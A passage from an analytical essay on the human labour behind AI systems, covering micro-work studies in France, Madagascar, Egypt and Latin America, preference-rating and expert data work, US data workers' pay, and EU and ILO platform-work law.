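In later fieldwork, the team turned to what kind of organisation supplies each role. In *Where does AI come from?*, published in *New Political Economy*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) combined the French data with studies they had carried out elsewhere between 2020 and 2022.

| Setting | Evidence | Main arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| France | 908 questionnaires, 92 interviews | People at home on platforms |
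| Madagascar | 294 questionnaires, interviews with 215 people (180 of them workers), observation at four companies | Small local companies, many with offices |
| Egypt | Interviews with managers of three companies | Small local companies |
| Spain and Latin America, with Venezuela as the main case | 2,428 questionnaires, 58 interviews | People at home on international marketplace platforms |

They found AI preparation everywhere, and it was the main business of the marketplace platforms. Verification and impersonation tended to go to suppliers that worked more like firms, with managers, training and a lasting relationship with the client. In Madagascar, they saw verification only in formal companies.

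Tubaro and colleagues attribute this to the client's needs. A company collecting voice recordings wants thousands of different speakers quickly, and a marketplace can supply them without anyone learning much about the product. Someone who checks a finished product has to apply the client's standards consistently and may see confidential material. When workers impersonate an AI, the client also needs them to be discreet, because customers could consider the impersonation fraud.

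Some arrangements fell between a marketplace and a firm. One French worker had a job like J.'s, checking whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client, an American technology company, used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor. A contractor in Italy managed the work from day to day. Tubaro and colleagues call such chains "deep labour", after the many layers of a deep-learning network.

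Their most striking case is the French shop-surveillance system that Braz and colleagues also cite. Some retail chains had installed "smart" cameras that were supposed to alert security guards to suspected shoplifters automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo, Madagascar, were doing the detecting. This is much better evidence of impersonation than anything in the 2020 article. But the researchers use it as an example of work that goes to a firm-like supplier, so it doesn't show that marketplace workers do much impersonation.

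An Egyptian company owner described a similar case, in which workers in a suburban Cairo office checked the feeds of Chinese face-recognition cameras. The researchers couldn't establish whether the workers were replacing the software or verifying its results.

The match between roles and organisations is plausible but less certain than it appears. Tubaro and colleagues expected it before they analysed the cases, and they don't report how many tasks of each kind they found in each type of organisation. They also reached workers through platforms in Latin America but largely through companies in Madagascar, which matters because impersonation is easier to spot in an office than on a marketplace, where workers rarely know what their answers are for. In Madagascar they saw impersonation in informal outfits as well as formal companies, which fits poorly with the idea that it requires a trusted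 and stable supplier.

They acknowledge several of the limits. They had different kinds of data from each place and chose only a few countries, so they could set the cases side by side but not compare them strictly or test cause and effect.

### Contracts and pay

The study also changes how the team explains bad working conditions. Much earlier writing blamed the lack of an employment contract, a natural explanation for anyone studying Mechanical Turk. Many of the Malagasy workers had contracts, along with desks, computers and colleagues. Their pay was steadier than a platform worker's, but the contracts were often short, wages came late, and pay rises didn't keep up with inflation. Casilli and colleagues report that performance bonuses made up about half of the workers' pay.

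Tubaro and colleagues conclude that data workers are badly off because they work outside the lead firm, the technology company that sells the AI and keeps most of the money. A contract with a struggling subcontractor gives them no claim on that money. Venezuelan workers had neither a contract nor a strong local economy to fall back on. They solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, for $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. One platform limited them to 10 percent of the tasks in its international projects, partly because of complaints about the quality of their work, which the researchers attribute to power cuts, slow internet and old computers.

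The Malagasy case shows that a contract isn't enough. It is harder to show that exclusion from the lead firm is the cause, because the study has no comparison group of people whom a technology company employs directly to do the same tasks. Without one, we can't easily separate the effect of being outside the firm from that of living in a poor country or doing work that many other people can do.

The DiPLab group has since studied Egypt again. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) collected 639 complete questionnaires in 2024 through the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker. Respondents spent about 12 hours a week on platforms and earned an average of $59 a month, when the monthly minimum wage was about $147. Three quarters said they depended on this income to pay their bills. Like the French questionnaire, this one was a paid task, so it probably reached the busiest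 workers first. But the researchers needed only about two weeks to recruit 292 respondents on Clickworker, although the earlier study had described only small companies in Egypt.

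## Whether AI will go on needing this work

Tubaro and colleagues conclude that AI developers' need for micro-work is structural. It would be temporary if developers needed labels only until their systems worked, and progress in unsupervised learning might then end it sooner. But they give a separate reason for expecting each of the three roles to last.

### Why the authors expect demand to last

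Tubaro, Casilli and Coville argue that AI preparation continues because the developers of most AI products never have enough data. The conditions in which people use the products keep changing. The recordings used to train a voice assistant in 2018 don't include the name of a singer who became famous in 2020, so its developer has to keep collecting new ones. Clients also raise their standards. They first asked workers to draw rectangles around cars, for example, and later to label every pixel.

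Tubaro, Casilli and Coville answer the point about unsupervised learning by arguing that somebody has to check a system's outputs, whether it learned from labels, from unlabelled data or by trial and error. They expect more of this verification work as companies sell AI to a wider range of users.

Impersonation continues partly because software sometimes fails and a person has to step in. Companies also have a reason to use people as long as some will do a task for less than a machine costs, so demand depends on wages as well as on technology.

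Tubaro, Casilli and Coville forecast that AI will go on needing this work if two conditions hold. AI has to remain based on statistical learning, because a return to "symbolic" AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, could change the balance between people and machines. Investors also have to keep funding AI. Both conditions have held so far, so later evidence is a fair test of the forecast.

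Tubaro, Casilli and Coville also concede that the human contribution doesn't have to go through platforms, because some companies hire employees for it, and that it doesn't have to be "micro", because labelling every pixel of a picture takes time and skill.

### What a lasting need leaves open

Even if AI always needs some human input, the amount could be small. Take verification. If a system produces *Q* outputs a month, people check a share *s* of them, and each check takes time *t*, the work comes to

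*H* = *Q* × *s* × *t*.

Suppose a voice assistant handles 10 million requests a month and people check 1 percent of them for ten seconds each. That makes about 278 hours of work. A few years later it handles 100 million requests a month, but it makes fewer mistakes and the company checks only 0.05 percent. Verification is still necessary, but the work has halved to about 139 hours even though use has grown tenfold. The argument establishes only that *s* stays above zero.

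General-purpose models could also weaken the economic argument for impersonation. A start-up that wanted software to recognise damage in photographs once had to pay for its own training set, and with few customers it was cheaper to pay people to examine the photographs. If the start-up can instead send each photograph to a general-purpose model and pay by the request, it avoids that large initial cost. People then have to compete with the price of a single request, and a two-cent task may no longer be cheaper.

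Conceding that the work can be long, skilled and done by employees makes the claim that AI has a "structural need" for people too easy to confirm, because almost any human involvement would count. A few thousand doctors and lawyers advising AI companies would be enough, even if platforms lost all their micro-workers. But Tubaro, Casilli and Coville were writing about micro-work when they made the claim and raised worries about low pay and interchangeable workers. Their claim about micro-work needs to be tested separately from the broader claim that AI needs some kind of human work.

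Tubaro and colleagues don't say what would prove them wrong. The clearest evidence against them would be a fall, over several years, in the total hours people spend on data work while AI use and investment kept growing. A similar fall in short, low-paid tasks would be enough to count against the narrower claim. The closure of one platform, even Mechanical Turk, isn't enough, because its clients could have gone elsewhere. Nor is an experiment in which a model labels pictures better and more cheaply than a crowd. It would show that those labels no longer require people, but clients might already have moved on to harder ones.

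### Training on human ratings

Tubaro, Casilli and Coville were wrong to think that reinforcement learning would stay confined to areas such as games, and the mistake affects their forecast. A program can play a game against itself millions of times, and the result of each game measures how well it played. A chatbot's answer to a question about tenancy law has no such result, so developers paid people to judge the answers.

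In a common version of the method, a worker sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, which gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*). The scores are set so that the probability of a worker preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

The probability is 50 percent if the two scores are equal and about 73 percent if they are 2 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot on new questions, shifting it towards answers that get high scores.

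This became a large source of work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people hired by companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI. They wrote examples of what a helpful assistant would say and rated the chatbot's best answers.

The mistake partly supports Tubaro, Casilli and Coville's argument, because a method they had set aside turned out to need people. But the method can also get a lot from a little human work, since the second model, once it has learned what raters prefer, can score far more answers than they saw. Developers can also have an existing model do the rating from written instructions. And in programming, as 凤凰网 explains, a computer can run the code and check whether it works, so a model can improve by trial and error without anyone rating each attempt.

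Rating doesn't fit neatly into the three roles. It resembles verification because the rater judges the output of a partly trained model, much as J. judged a voice assistant's transcripts. But its purpose is to train the model further, which makes it preparation, and the model may not be on sale yet. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (2020) reserves verification for products already on the market. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, places it more loosely at the stage when a model is running, and includes "red teaming", in which workers try to provoke a model into harmful outputs. Rating fits this wider definition better, but the definition blurs the line between verification and preparation.

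### From clicks to expertise

Katya (not her real name) was a freelance journalist before moving into content marketing, much of which AI later automated. She was out of work when Mercor, a company that sells training data, invited her to apply. An AI interviewed her, and she agreed to a background check and to monitoring software on her computer.

Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose AI the work was for. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for the deposit on a flat.

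A few days later Mercor offered her another job, evaluating a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. The first job was clearly preparation and the second looks like verification, though she couldn't know whether the client would also use her judgements for training.

According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for this kind of work because few occupations have an equivalent of the tests programmers run on code. A computer can't check whether a financial analysis is good in the same way, so the companies pay professionals to write down what "good" means. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more, though even the most highly qualified workers are expendable.

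This is good evidence that AI companies still buy human input and will pay a lot for some of it. But it does little to show that the need for micro-work will last, since Katya's tasks took hours and depended on her experience as a writer. Like D., who circled tomatoes, she didn't know what her work was for and had no protection when it stopped.

Spending can also rise while the hours of work fall. Suppose a developer wants to score a million answers to 1,000 questions about finance. If a person spends two minutes rating each answer, the job takes about 33,000 hours, which costs $500,000 at $15 an hour. Alternatively, an analyst could spend four hours writing criteria for each question, and a model could apply them to the answers. At $125 an hour this also costs $500,000, but it takes only 4,000 hours, almost 90% fewer.

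That makes the industry's market estimates hard to use as evidence for either side. In 2020 Tubaro and colleagues cited a forecast that sales of data generation and annotation would grow from over $500 million in 2018 to $1.2 billion in 2023. Tubaro has since cited a figure of $3.77 billion for 2024 and a forecast of $17.1 billion for 2030, which implies growth of about 29 percent a year. The estimates come from different firms, which may not count the same services, and neither includes the number of hours worked.

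Even if the industry always needs experts, that wouldn't give any particular expert a lasting job. Katya's work lasted two days. Once a model can do what a copywriter does, the developer has less reason to pay copywriters to describe it and may move on to accountants. This is Gray and Suri's last-mile paradox again, at much higher rates of pay.

Some contractors have tried to use AI to do their work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several people hired to help train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors check for such use. If this is right, some workers thought a model's answers would pass for theirs, while the client still considered human answers worth paying for. The report doesn't establish whether the model's answers were as good as human ones.

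### Hours and pay among US data workers

Lower-paid data work continues despite the high rates paid to experts. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Many of these workers get their jobs through chains of contractors that serve large technology companies. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

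Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce actual hourly pay to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance.

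The survey also gives reason to doubt how much protection human checking provides. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 percent of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Even if AI goes on needing people to check it, companies may not pay for careful checks.

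Of the workers surveyed, 36 percent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52 percent to replace other people's. These beliefs are weak evidence about the future, since workers often don't know what their tasks are for. The survey also had a small sample and was published by a union that campaigns for these workers, so it is more useful as a record of conditions than as a measure of the whole workforce.

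The same report mentions hundreds of workers in India who remotely kept the checkout running at Amazon Go, a chain of shops without cashiers, while customers thought it was automatic. Together with the shop cameras that people watched from Madagascar, this suggests that impersonation isn't limited to struggling start-ups, since Amazon could certainly afford machine learning. But the brief mention doesn't make clear whether the workers decided what a shopper had bought, which would clearly be impersonation, or corrected the software's decisions afterwards, which would be verification.

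### Whether labour standards depend on the forecast

Tubaro and colleagues expect demand for this work to last, so they call for long-term policies, labour standards for the work behind AI, and more transparency towards workers and the public. They mention possible routes, including workers' organisations, a new legal category between employee and self-employed, and stronger use of existing labour law.

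Most of the case for protecting these workers doesn't depend on whether AI will go on needing them. A. watched terrorist videos for several weeks, and she would have had the same claim to protection even if nobody had ever needed a moderator again. Construction workers have safety rules even though every building gets finished. In some ways temporary work needs more protection, because people who will soon lose it need notice and help finding other work. Whether the work lasts matters more for measures that take years to bring benefits, such as career paths or a new legal category.

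The law also changes more slowly than this work does. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that France was not going to meet it and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. A directive generally gives workers no rights against a private company until national law puts it into effect, so French micro-workers will have to wait for that law.

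The directive was written with drivers and couriers in mind, but it also covers micro-work. Its preamble mentions platforms that split work into small online tasks "such as tagging". It applies to platforms that organise paid work at a client's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The platform can be based anywhere, but the work must be done in the EU.

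Under its best-known rule, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law has to presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This may not help someone who tags pictures for an hour a week and chooses which tasks to take. Someone in Katya's position, with monitoring software and a supervisor, would have a better case.

Other protections don't require employee status. For example, platforms may not process data about a worker's private conversations or emotional state, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. According to the preamble, platforms should also give written reasons when they refuse to pay for completed work, which matters to workers whose clients can reject a task.

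The European Union also requires equal protection for people who reach a platform through an intermediary. This could help the French worker whose voice-assistant job came through a chain of companies in several countries. The rule does not cover the people in Antananarivo who watched French shops, because they were not working in the EU. It also does not apply to an ordinary European outsourcing firm that uses no platform, although general labour law does. Tubaro warns that rules for platform labour may be inadequate for data work, much of which now goes through firms and across borders. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville concede that the work need not run through platforms, which weakens the case for relying on platform law.

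The directive's transparency rules also differ from what Tubaro, Casilli and Coville wanted. The rules cover the automated systems that manage workers. They would not require anyone to tell D. why the circles around tomatoes were needed, or to tell shoppers that a person was watching the camera.

A newer treaty, Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy, reaches further. The International Labour Organization adopted it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026), includes self-employed workers, and gives platform workers the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano, in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026),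 thinks this right should protect online workers from harmful content, which would have mattered to A. He is a labour lawyer who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, and governments may read the clause more narrowly.

The Convention could protect platform workers in Madagascar or Kenya, which the EU directive cannot do. But it binds only the countries that ratify it, as Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, points out. The United States, home to many of the companies that buy this work, voted against it.
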